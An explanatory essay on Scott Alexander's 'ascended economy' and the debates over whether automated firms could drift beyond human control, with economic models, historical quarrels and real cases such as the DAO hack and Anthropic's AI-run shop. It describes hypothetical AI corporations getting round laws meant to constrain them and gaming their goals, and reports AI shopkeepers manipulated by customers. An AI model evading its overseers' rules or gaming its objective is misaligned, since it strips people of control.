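# Scott Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" and the idea of an economy that no longer serves humans

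## What the two essays argue

An ascended economy is one that has drifted so far from human control that it no longer has any relation to human purposes. Machines do the work, algorithms own and manage the firms, and the firms sell to other firms. The name comes from Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He set out the idea most fully in *Ascended Economy?*, a post of 30 May 2016. Much of the reasoning behind it appeared earlier in *Meditations on Moloch*, his long essay of 30 July 2014 on how competition can leave everyone with an outcome that nobody wanted. Together the two essays raise the question of whether ordinary competition could produce an economy that serves no human being, without anyone intending it.

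### Traps, and what holds them back

The title of the 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch", comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever in civilisation crushes people. Alexander asks how a system can keep going when everyone inside it hates it. He answers that each person responds sensibly to incentives, and together their responses produce a result none of them would have chosen.

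Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, a competition in which each party must give up something it values to keep up, leaving all of them worse off. He had earlier illustrated the idea with a story about fish farms, which the blogger behind Nintil retells in a long reply to the essay. A thousand farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes any money. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each makes $700. An owner who then switches his filter off makes $999, while the other owners drop to $699 and soon notice the loss.

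Another example in the same essay, about rats, matters more for what came later. A few rats land on an island full of food, where they live well and make art. They breed until the island holds ten thousand, which is all it can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct within a few generations. This can happen without any rat ceasing to love art, because the rats that love it leave fewer descendants. Alexander thinks a firm in a cutthroat industry is in much the same position. The owner might like to pay better wages, but a rival who pays less will undercut him.

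Alexander names four things that hold the traps back and keep most people from living like rats on a full island. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast for a time, and Alexander thinks modern people live in a similar period, rich enough to bother with music and philosophy. The second is physical limits. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so at some point cruelty becomes unprofitable. The third is that firms have to satisfy customers and politicians have to satisfy voters, which ties success in the competition to what people want. The fourth is coordination, which includes laws, social codes and anything else that combines an agreement with a way of enforcing it.

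Alexander considers coordination the only good reason the traps have not fully taken effect. He calls the other three reasons "bad", and he expects technology to erode all four. Drugs and tracking devices loosen the physical limits. If people could copy minds like files, the copies would use up any surplus as fast as it appeared. He also complained that people were already building ways to trade that no government could police even in principle.

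For the ascended economy, the important restraint is the need to satisfy people. Alexander tests it on an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans. The plantation would sacrifice anything for an edge over its rivals, but Americans would stop buying if the coffee got worse, and Ethiopians would stop working there if conditions got too bad. So it treats both groups tolerably well. Then he changes the facts one at a time. If the owners find a pesticide that raises yields but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing, they sacrifice the drinkers' health. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, wages and conditions fall to the limit of what workers can physically endure. If somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the pickers lose their jobs and the owners no longer have any reason to care about them. Things that neither workers nor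 customers value, such as a rare bird's habitat, never had any protection.

Later in the essay, Alexander applies the robot case to everyone. Once a machine can do whatever a person with an IQ of 80 can do, better and cheaper, employers have no reason to hire that person. The same then happens to people with IQs of 120 and 180. Unless there is what he calls a "spectacular social safety net", people without wages have no money, so they stop being customers too. Capitalism excludes more and more people "until eventually it locks out the human race entirely".

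That is still some way from an ascended economy, because the 2014 essay never describes firms that keep themselves going by trading only with one another. Alexander doesn't say who buys the coffee once nobody earns a wage, and he allows in a parenthesis that a few capitalists who own the robots might do well, which would leave some humans at the end of the supply chain. He comes closest to the idea when he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a society of economic marvels with no conscious being to benefit from them. The essay does explain that firms would drop people because each step is profitable for the firm that takes it.

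The blogger behind Nintil thinks this reasoning assumes people are wholly selfish, and that it becomes much weaker if they are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Real prisoners often cooperate when researchers put them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do better by betraying the other. Most such games in ordinary life also repeat, which rewards good behaviour. Perfect competition exists only in textbooks, and firms that are hurting each other by competing sometimes merge, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. In the plantation example, a poisoned customer can sue. If coffee drinkers cared enough about the pickers, they could pay extra for "Fair Employment" coffee, picked by hand. And the owners of the robots would be so rich that giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth might be enough for everyone else.

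Much of the blogger's argument is right when people can see the trap and talk to one another, but it works less well for the rats. The outcome there depends on which rats multiply, so if the unkind minority grows faster, a kind majority only delays the outcome. The blogger replies that the rats could fence off plots or punish those that overconsume, but this is a form of coordination, which is already on Alexander's list. The hand-picked coffee example has another problem, because it relies on customers who have money and care about the pickers, and Alexander worries about a time when the customers have lost their incomes too.

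### From emulated workers to the battery company

Alexander (2016) first described firms with no people in them in *Book Review*, posted two days before the essay on the ascended economy. It reviews *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expects engineers to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch. Employers could copy these emulated people, or "ems", as often as they liked, so wages would fall to the cost of renting the hardware. The economy might double every month or even every day. Hanson doesn't think this would be a dystopia, because employers would mostly copy people who enjoy hard work.

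Alexander followed the same pressure further than Hanson had. Hanson allowed that engineers could make small changes to an em's mind, and suggested that ems might suppress their own sexuality to save time. Alexander asked why anyone would stop there. An employer could keep every worker on a software version of the stimulant Adderall, or control when the worker's reward centre is activated. If employers made full use of such changes, he could see "almost no interesting difference" between a world of ems and one with nobody in it. He pictured a spectrum from the present world, through ems with leisure and then ems without it, to what he called "Nick Land's Ascended Economy".

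Land is a British philosopher known for writing about capitalism as a process that accelerates beyond human direction. Hanson, as Alexander reads him, describes the participants in a fast-growing economy and stresses how much they resemble us. Land describes the economy itself, as though it were becoming an agent that reshapes civilisation to serve growth. Alexander also focused on the economy itself but rejected Land's approval of the result. He thought Land had confused a maximally efficient economy with God. In 2014 he had similarly written that Land missed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so greater power does not guarantee better goals. Alexander warned more than once that he might be misreading Land, and he described the later essay only as "inspired by" him.

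Hanson replied to the review on his own blog, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, and focused more on value than on forecasting. He accused Alexander of seeing worth only in leisure, sex and idle thought, which he found odd in a psychiatrist with a demanding job who also wrote long essays. Hanson argued that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he saw no reason to consider work-focused ems worthless. He also doubted that the drugged and lobotomised worker would outcompete others, because breaks raise output, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendship and love help people build alliances. In his view, evolution kept these traits because they were useful, so competition would more likely repair and reuse them than discard them.

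This is a fair objection to the claim that an em economy would be empty from the start. But Hanson limits it to the early em era and says he offers no "long term assurances". It also doesn't apply to a firm that contains no minds at all, which is the kind Alexander described next.

His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life. The workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the far end of the chain a suburban mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit passes through a crowd of people who each want something besides profit. Alexander then removes them:

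1. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, replaces the inventor.
2. Robots replace the workers.
3. A "superintelligent business-running algorithm" replaces the chief executive.
4. An investment fund that is itself under an algorithm's control replaces the human owners.
5. The mothers disappear as customers, and the company sells its batteries for trucks that haul raw materials between other companies.

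By the fourth step, the company is what Alexander calls an ascended corporation, with machines or algorithms as its workers, managers and owners. The fifth step removes its last connection to anything outside the economy. He then supposes that the same has happened everywhere. Algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which supply other algorithm-run companies. They open mines, build railways and factories, and perhaps travel to other planets for more raw materials. This economy would show every sign of growth, but it would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

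Alexander gives a competitive reason for the first four of the five steps. The first three each save the firm money. For the fourth, he argues that hedge fund managers get rich by taking a cut, so an automated fund that takes none would have an advantage. Programmers were trying to build leaderless investment funds that spring. He gives no such reason for the fifth step. A company gains nothing by losing its customers, and he only asks the reader to imagine that they have gone. In the earlier review he had remarked that most consumers are already companies, governments and organisations, but that doesn't settle much, because a haulage firm that buys batteries may still be delivering groceries to somebody. After readers objected, he used the second post to sketch a steel company and a mining-robot company that buy from each other, though he doubted that anyone would set up such a loop except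 by accident. He also quietly dropped a sentence from the review in which there were "no humans left".

### Why he thought such firms would escape control

Alexander thought that if people remained owners, things could go very well for a while, particularly if governments or charities gave every citizen a few shares. But he foresaw trouble with regulation. Human-run companies already pollute, fund biased science and hunt for loopholes, because the law requires them to act against their goal of making money. An ascended corporation would have the same goal and only the scruples programmed into it. It could also exist as software spread across many countries, with no head office for the police to visit.

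Alexander illustrates this with an automated version of Uber. If a government banned the company, a programmer could write a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a small cut to anyone who lends it the computing power to run. Alexander argues that the police could arrest the programmer but couldn't destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger. That seems too strong, because the drivers still work on the streets of a particular city, and heavy fines on a few hundred of them might persuade the rest to quit without anyone touching the code. The argument is more persuasive for firms that deal only in data or money.

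Alexander's deeper argument is that ascended corporations, whether or not they hide, turn "the political problem of regulating corporations" into the scientific problem of Friendly AI. Friendly AI is an older name for the problem of building AI whose goals are good for people. He considers a corporation that would pave over the Amazon for profit. Brazil forbids it, and the programmers have told the corporation to obey local law. Because the rule blocks its goal, the corporation will find a way round the rule if it is clever enough. Bostrom had already warned against controlling AI like this. The goal is also unsafe if taken literally. A corporation built to maximise shareholder value has no instruction to keep its shareholders alive, and it might break into the stock exchange and set its own share price to infinity. So a legislature could no longer solve the problem by adding rules. Someone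 would have to get the goals right in the first place, and Alexander thought nobody knew how.

Alexander did not predict an ascended economy. "I don't think the future will be like this," he wrote in the last part of the essay, and he called the scenario nowhere near weird enough to be real. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought the world would end up with "something like this" if human-level AI was hard to build, no sudden explosion followed, growth was fast, and ems did not supply the labour. The first few years might be fine. Later the corporations would themselves become superintelligent. People would at least have seen this coming, but by then the smartest entities would be encrypted and beyond regulation.

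### What he has written since

Alexander's best-known later forecast, *AI 2027*, has the same order of events. In this April 2025 scenario, which he co-wrote, AI systems speed up AI research until an intelligence explosion occurs within months. He discussed it on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* with his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before. At the time, Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that things would move as fast as the scenario.

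Alexander (2026) estimated the timing of this sequence in *My AI Opinions*, published that June. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gave it an even chance of arriving by 2034, and estimated how long later developments would take.

| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
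| AI is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

AI is still forecast to overtake human geniuses before it has spread through the economy, which fits Alexander's 2016 verdict. But the median date for the most powerful kind of AI is now the same as for the automation of half of all knowledge work. In the scenario he thinks most likely, AGI comes in 2031, and both the automation of more than half of jobs and full superintelligence arrive around the late 2030s. That leaves several years in which machines take over a growing share of the economy before any explosion, which his 2016 verdict left hardly any room for. He doesn't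 make this comparison, but these figures weaken his old reason for dismissing the ascended economy.

On ownership, Alexander has moved the other way. In his 2014 account, a handful of lucky capitalists owned the robots and everyone else was out of luck. By the mid-2020s others were making a version of that argument. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander discussed an essay arguing that once AI does all the work, including founding companies, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate and today's inequality will become permanent. His January 2026 post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, made fun of the fear. He called capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and limitless plenty, and wrote that even then people would be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away a tenth of his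 wealth. The Nintil blogger had made a very similar argument to him about the owners of the robots.

The June statement has a more careful version, with a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. Alexander reasons that many people would have a stake in the AI economy through index funds, pension accounts, land and shares in AI companies. They might prefer to keep the existing legal and political order and enjoy the gains, and their taxes and generosity could support everyone else. This assumes that human owners can still enforce their property rights.

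He doesn't take this for granted. He writes that people could pass the point of no return because AI "controlled enough of the government/economy" that they could no longer coordinate to change course. He also thinks commercial incentives alone would be a poor safeguard. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity at 20% with the effort companies were making on safety in mid-2026, and would raise it to 50% if they pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage. Both figures concern AIs with bad goals of their own. He lists no separate probability for the danger he described in 2016, an economy that grows for no one's sake.

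## Whether an economy could run without human customers

The simplest economy without human customers is Alexander's pair of firms, a steel company and a mining-robot company that buy from each other. Each sells for money but will also trade its product for the other's if the price is low enough. Alexander imagined the pair filling the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anyone else wanted them. Whether they could keep going can be partly worked out with arithmetic.

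### The arithmetic of the loop

Alexander gave no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore to make 12 tonnes before it wears out. The loop's growth factor (its output in one round divided by the inputs needed to run it again) is 12/10, or 1.2. At that rate, a hundred robots become about 619 after ten rounds without any person buying anything.

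Real robots would also need things that neither firm makes, such as chips and electricity. If each robot has to trade 3 of its 12 tonnes for these, 9 tonnes remain for building, so the growth factor is 0.9 and the loop dies out.

| Steel each robot gives up, out of 12 tonnes | Steel left for new robots | Growth factor | 100 robots after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 tonnes | 1.2 | 619 |
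| 1 tonne | 11 tonnes | 1.1 | 259 |
| 2 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1.0 | 100 |
| 3 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 0.9 | 35 |

So a loop that has to trade away a quarter of its output cannot survive. To last, it would have to make nearly everything it uses, so it would need chip factories, power stations and mines, along with all the firms that supply them. Alexander admitted he didn't know whether such a loop could produce a whole economy's worth of goods, but added that "you only need one".

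The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the general case in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he first presented at Princeton in 1932. In his model, firms make goods mostly out of other goods, and production can be circular. Doubling the inputs doubles the output. Workers get the necessities of life, which count as a cost of production, and all other income is reinvested. Land, labour and other natural factors are unlimited.

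Von Neumann wanted to know which production processes firms would use, what prices they would charge and how fast everything would grow. He wrote α for the factor by which the whole economy expands in each round and β for the interest factor, so that 5% interest makes β equal to 1.05. Two conditions have to hold:

- For every good, α × the amount that all processes use up ≤ the amount that they produce.
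- For every process, β × the cost of its inputs ≥ the value of its outputs.

Under the first condition, the economy can't use more of a good than it has made, and any good left over has a price of zero. Under the second, no process earns more than the rate of interest, and firms abandon any process that earns less. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α and β are equal. In the steel loop both are 1.2, so steel lent for one round earns 20%. He also noted that α could fall below 1 if the available processes are simply unproductive, as they are when each robot gives up 3 tonnes. (He would have counted those 3 tonnes among the inputs, for a factor of 12/13, or about 0.92, but the loop still shrinks.)

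Von Neumann's model has no shoppers. Each good gets its price from its use in making other goods, and the demand comes from expanding firms, which buy one another's output. This weakens a common objection to full automation, which the economist Branko Milanovic makes in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*. He argues that if production employs nobody, total wages are close to zero, and it becomes unclear who could buy the output.

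People can still take a share, but growth slows. *Von Neumann System*, on the History of Economic Thought (HET) website, describes a version that Michio Morishima published in 1960, in which workers spend their wages and owners consume a fraction of their profits. In the steel loop, the profit is 2 tonnes per robot. If the owners consume half of it, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

### An older quarrel about coal and iron

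Marxist economists had argued over the same idea before von Neumann put it into equations. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky published a book on English industrial crises in 1894. *Tugan-Baranovsky and the West* (Allisson, 2022) explains that he made new use of Marx's reproduction schemes, which are tables showing how the output of each sector becomes the input of another. He concluded that crises come from a lack of proportion between sectors, and that if the proportions were right, consumers could buy less and less without causing a glut.

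*Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Nikolai Bukharin, 1925) quotes a passage in which Tugan-Baranovsky imagines that machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps the "colossus of machines" running. He argued that if the capitalists then choose to consume less, industry can keep producing coal and iron in order to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out. He granted that this might sound like nonsense but insisted that it was true. Rosa Luxemburg, who thought capitalism could not expand without buyers from outside it, mocked him for holding that capitalist production "creates its own market".

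Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, disagreed with both of them. He argued that firms build machines to make particular goods, such as looms to make linen, so more iron leads sooner or later to more consumer goods. If nobody buys these, the collapse spreads back up the supply chain to the mines. This is a good description of the economy he knew, and it would apply to any automated economy that still made cloth and groceries.

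It doesn't rule out a loop that makes neither. Bukharin also considered that case, and conceded that a general glut would be impossible in a closed circle of coal and iron, because too much iron would mean too little coal. He objected that such production would have no connection with human consumption, and that the last worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. Alexander would have agreed that it was pointless. The argument leaves open whether anyone would ever build such a loop.

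### How a loop could form

Alexander doubted that an economy could run without human customers. He argued that the first firms have to sell to people, because there are no other firms yet. Later firms can sell to those firms, but every chain begins with something a person wanted. A rich enough person could pay for a closed loop of firms that sell only to each other, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would. He also thought that people would always be the "stockholders of last resort", because even when companies own other companies, some human must have put up the first money. He was less sure of this argument and added "is this right?" in brackets.

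The one exception Alexander allowed was that an economy could stop serving humans by accident. He mentioned two pricing algorithms that had pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million, but he worried more about gradual drift. Suppose a hundred layers of firms stand between a mining company and the people it ultimately serves, and each layer's goal differs slightly from that of the layer below it. The hundredth layer's goal could be very different from what those people want. If each layer keeps 99% of the previous layer's aim, about 37% of the original is left after a hundred layers (0.99^100).

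That calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors. A steelmaker whose product no longer suits the carmaker loses the order, and the carmaker loses its own customers if the cars are bad. If some check restored the aim after every ten layers, it would never fall below about 90%. Errors in different directions would also partly cancel out. But the check that markets provide is profit, and some businesses pass it while doing very little for anyone. Alexander's example is a plan to float trading platforms halfway between New York and London, so that their owners could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. Losing customers would never correct such a business, because it makes its money by reacting before other traders do. Alexander didn't know how much of an economy could consist of businesses like this.

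Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, describes how an economy could lose its human customers without any accident. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, asks which firms would survive if AI were extremely advanced and governments did almost nothing to restrain markets. He assumes that firms grow mainly by reinvesting what remains of their output after wages, payments to the households that supply capital, wear and tear, and taxes. Every payment to a person therefore slows a firm's growth. In this scenario, wages fall to subsistence, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Firms that pay profits to households grow more slowly than firms that other firms own, or that nobody effectively owns. The fastest-growing firms eventually displace the others, and demand consists of little except firms' own investment. Pueyo writes that this "would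 serve no purpose".

This supplies the competitive reason missing from the last step of the battery company's story. Firms that pay people less can gain on firms that pay them more, and then people have less to spend. The effect can start very small. Alexander had imagined a philanthropist endowing an automated charity with a built-in goal of more mathematics research, and he reasoned that it would matter only as much as its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%. But if the endowment starts with that share, reinvests everything and grows by a factor of 1.2 a round, while people consume half their profits and their holdings grow by a factor of 1.1, it owns half of everything after about 80 rounds.

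Pueyo concludes too quickly that a company that keeps its earnings escapes its owners. A company that pays no dividend still belongs to its shareholders, who can vote for a payout or sell their shares, which are now a claim on a larger company. Reinvestment cuts people off only if nobody held a claim to begin with, as with the endowment, or if the owners can no longer enforce theirs. Pueyo thinks owners couldn't enforce their claims for long. He compares people who live off such firms to parasites, which take resources from organisms more capable than themselves. Parasites survive their high death rates by breeding in huge numbers, and shareholders can't do that. But the comparison assumes that the firms would resist their owners, and that resistance would have to come from the way people build the firms or from the law.

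### Murphy's reply

Robert Murphy, an Austrian-school economist, thought Alexander had forgotten who owns things. He made this argument in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market organisation in the United States. He began with two objections that he called "mere quibbles".

One quibble is that steel and robots can't turn into each other forever without losses, because that would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Losses would eventually stop a closed system, but Alexander's robots dig up new ore and could run on sunlight. Plants multiply under the same physical laws. The other quibble is that if a unit of steel always exchanges for a unit of robots, the business earns no return, and no investor would accept that when interest rates are positive. Murphy is right about a loop with a growth factor of exactly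 1, but with a factor of 1.2, an investor who puts in 10 tonnes gets 12 back.

His main objection, that somebody owns the iron ore, is much stronger. If people own it and charge a royalty of one sixth of the steel, they take 2 tonnes of every 12, and the loop can replace its worn-out robots but never add to them. A higher royalty makes the loop shrink, and a lower one lets it grow. But as it grows, so does the owners' income, and they will spend some of that on things they want, which gives other firms a reason to serve them. Von Neumann's model avoids the problem only because natural factors are unlimited in it, so nobody can charge for them. Murphy adds that people who dislike the thought of robots filling the solar system can get the same protection there by assigning property rights to its parts.

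Murphy also argued that all prices lead back to final customers. Land that grows grapes is expensive because people will pay for wine. Carl Menger set out this theory of value in 1871, and Bukharin had used it against Tugan-Baranovsky, who accepted it. If coal is valuable because it will eventually become linen and boots, Bukharin asked, what is it worth when it only ever becomes more coal? Von Neumann's equations give such coal a price based on what it helps to produce. Murphy's theory describes an economy whose final customers are people, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will be. He preferred "customers" to "consumers" so that the term would include charities and foundations, and Alexander's mathematics charity would count as a customer in this sense.

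A reader of Murphy's blog identified a weakness in the ownership argument. Murphy had written that machines would control only what they had earned by providing goods and services to the original human owners. The reader asked why efficient robots couldn't earn enough to buy all the land and ore. Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, replied with a comparison to enslaved people in the United States in 1855. He argued that they could not have built a separate economy by accident, because the law treated them as property and an owner had to deliberately decide to free them. Similarly, someone might program robots to explore the solar system and stop taking orders, but that would be a choice. The reader answered that a group that saved could still buy out a group that gradually spent its capital, without anyone breaking a law.

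Murphy's answer works for robots, which can't own anything, but less well for companies, which already own land in their own names and can own one another. A foundation has no shareholders. So his argument depends on every chain of ownership ending in a living person who hasn't sold their stake, an assumption Alexander had questioned.

### Whether people would stay the owners

In the most comfortable version of this future, people live on income from the land and companies they own while AIs do essentially all the work. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, describes such a world in about 2100. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that this arrangement would last, even if nobody stole anything. In *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he notes that the landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled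 politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but was a minor force within one or two centuries. Revolutions explain this decline in some countries, but it happened peacefully in others, including England.

Millidge attributes this to a change in which kind of capital was valuable. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and most of the people who understood them weren't landowners. A landlord who rented out a site for a factory didn't know how much the factory would make, so he couldn't charge the full amount, and the industrialist kept the difference and reinvested it. Buying a bit of everything is hard because index funds hold established companies, and much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. Owners also have limited control over managers, who know far more about the business. Millidge expects all of these problems to be worse when the managers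 are AIs.

Millidge calculates that if existing owners lose 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically, and half of it is gone after 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents capture less than half of new value, in which case their share would shrink much faster. The calculation assumes that nothing flows back through taxes or purchases, and it measures owners' share of the total, not their absolute wealth. With the steel loop's growth of 20% a round, owners who lost 1% each time would still get 18.8% richer every round. Millidge expects that people might live far better than they do now while losing control of the economy.

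One reader of his essay pointed out that the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were working for themselves. If AIs reliably did what their owners wanted, it would be as though a matching share of the industrialists and workers had worked to enrich the aristocrats instead, and wealth would not leak away from the owners.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a fuller argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to a 2025 paper on how people might gradually lose influence as machines replace them. If AIs earn no wages, he writes, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, their numbers can grow so fast that competition may push wages down to the cost of running them. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also doesn't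 see why competition would favour AIs that own property. A human owner can let an AI run everything unsupervised and still keep the profits, so remaining the owner is no disadvantage against rivals. Davidson expects wealth to end up with a small number of people, which is a serious problem but a different one from an economy that serves nobody.

This is a good answer to Pueyo, at least where AIs are loyal. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper, replied that it relies too heavily on the state. Index funds run into the difficulty Millidge described, and both property and taxes depend on a government that enforces them. Income can also be collected in someone's name without being under their control. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from thirteenth-century customs collectors. The king once had a large say in what they collected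 and could spend the money, but he no longer has either power.

Davidson answered that people wouldn't need index funds, because AIs could invest for them the way venture capitalists do now. At the time of their debate, most Americans and Canadians couldn't legally buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but such rules would exclude AIs at least as strictly, so they mainly favour some people over others. Davidson also asked why property rights would matter more than they do today, when everything already depends on them. They would matter more because people would no longer have wages to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings today can earn more, but if everyone lived on capital or taxes, anyone who lost that income might starve, as a pensioner who loses his pension might now.

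In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AIs own property, arguing that they would then hesitate to seize what people own, because other AIs would learn that nobody's property was safe. He accepts that this fails if the AIs would gain more by switching to a different rule, such as property for AIs only, or if a single AI became so powerful that it needed no one else. Murphy's critic would recognise another drawback, which is that AIs that can own property can save and buy the ore.

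## What automated firms and markets have done so far

In 2016, Alexander could point to two real cases of machines doing business with little supervision: a pair of pricing programs on Amazon and an investment fund run by code. In 2025 and 2026, companies went further and gave AI models real shops to run.

### The $23 million book

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic out-of-print text. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page until he worked out the pricing pattern, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

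Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made its new copy the cheapest by a small margin. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed the markup to cover buying profnath's copy and posting it on if somebody placed an order. Each rule made sense separately, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 a day (0.9983 × 1.270589), which doubled it roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would pass $23 million in about seven weeks.

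The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath charged $106.23, bordeebook followed with $134.97, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed.

Eisen mentions no sale at any of these prices, and the prices could rise without one because each program set its price as a multiple of the other's. This supports Alexander's worry that automated trade could drift away from what people want by accident. It is much weaker evidence for a closed loop of firms, because only the listed prices grew, and raising them used no steel, electricity or money. Both sellers were still hoping for a human buyer. Eisen thought there must be other spirals like this, since a spiral needs only two sellers whose multipliers have a product above 1. But if profnath had undercut its rival by 22%, the product would have been about 0.99 and both prices would have slowly fallen.

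### The DAO

The fund was the DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". Alexander described it as leaderless, with members voting on where the money went, and wondered why anyone would want a democratic venture fund. By the time its token sale closed on 28 May 2016, two days before his essay, investors had put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record of payments and can also run programs. The DAO was one of these programs, but people still chose its investments. People called curators decided which proposals could go to a vote, token-holders voted on them, and the program paid the winners.

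On 17 June, before the fund had invested in anything, an attacker began to drain it. Members could leave by having the program move their share of the ether into an offshoot of the fund. The program sent the ether before reducing the member's balance. The attacker wrote a second program that, each time it received a payment, requested another while the balance was still unchanged. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund's total.

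Nobody had the authority to switch the DAO off, but its rules required the stolen ether to stay in the offshoot for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. On 20 July most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved the ether to a place where investors could reclaim it. A minority thought nobody should ever rewrite the record and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

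The SEC, the American securities regulator, later investigated whether the DAO and the people associated with it had sold unregistered securities. It brought no charges, but its 2017 report confirmed that the sponsors of such offerings had to obey securities law.

Alexander had written that firms like this would be "near-impossible to regulate". The rescue is evidence against this, because the people whose computers ran the program could overrule it. But no government ordered them to, and they couldn't make the minority who disagreed go along. They also had an obvious victim to help. They might not have intervened against an automated business that made the network's users richer while harming outsiders.

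### Shops with an AI in charge

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing firm. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves, and the firm also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The instructions called Claudius "the owner" of the business, but this was only a role, since the law doesn't let an AI own anything.

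The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. It bought a lot of tungsten cubes, an office craze, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one customer's estimate were 99% of its market. When that customer pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it agree to requests too readily.

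A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claudius ran on newer models, could see what each item had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. People still had to approve purchases, deliver the goods and step in when customers caused trouble. One customer persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected its chief executive. The *Wall Street Journal* also tested a machine in its newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters talked the machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

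Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 the office machine was doing so well that Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted humans could do much better. Petersson is promoting his own work, but Anthropic's results had also been improving. He also admitted that the AI does best when the business is simple.

Andon's two larger businesses show how much harder it is to run a real shop. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited on a sunny afternoon and found the shop empty. When the reporter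 asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops. The reporter also found that by September the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

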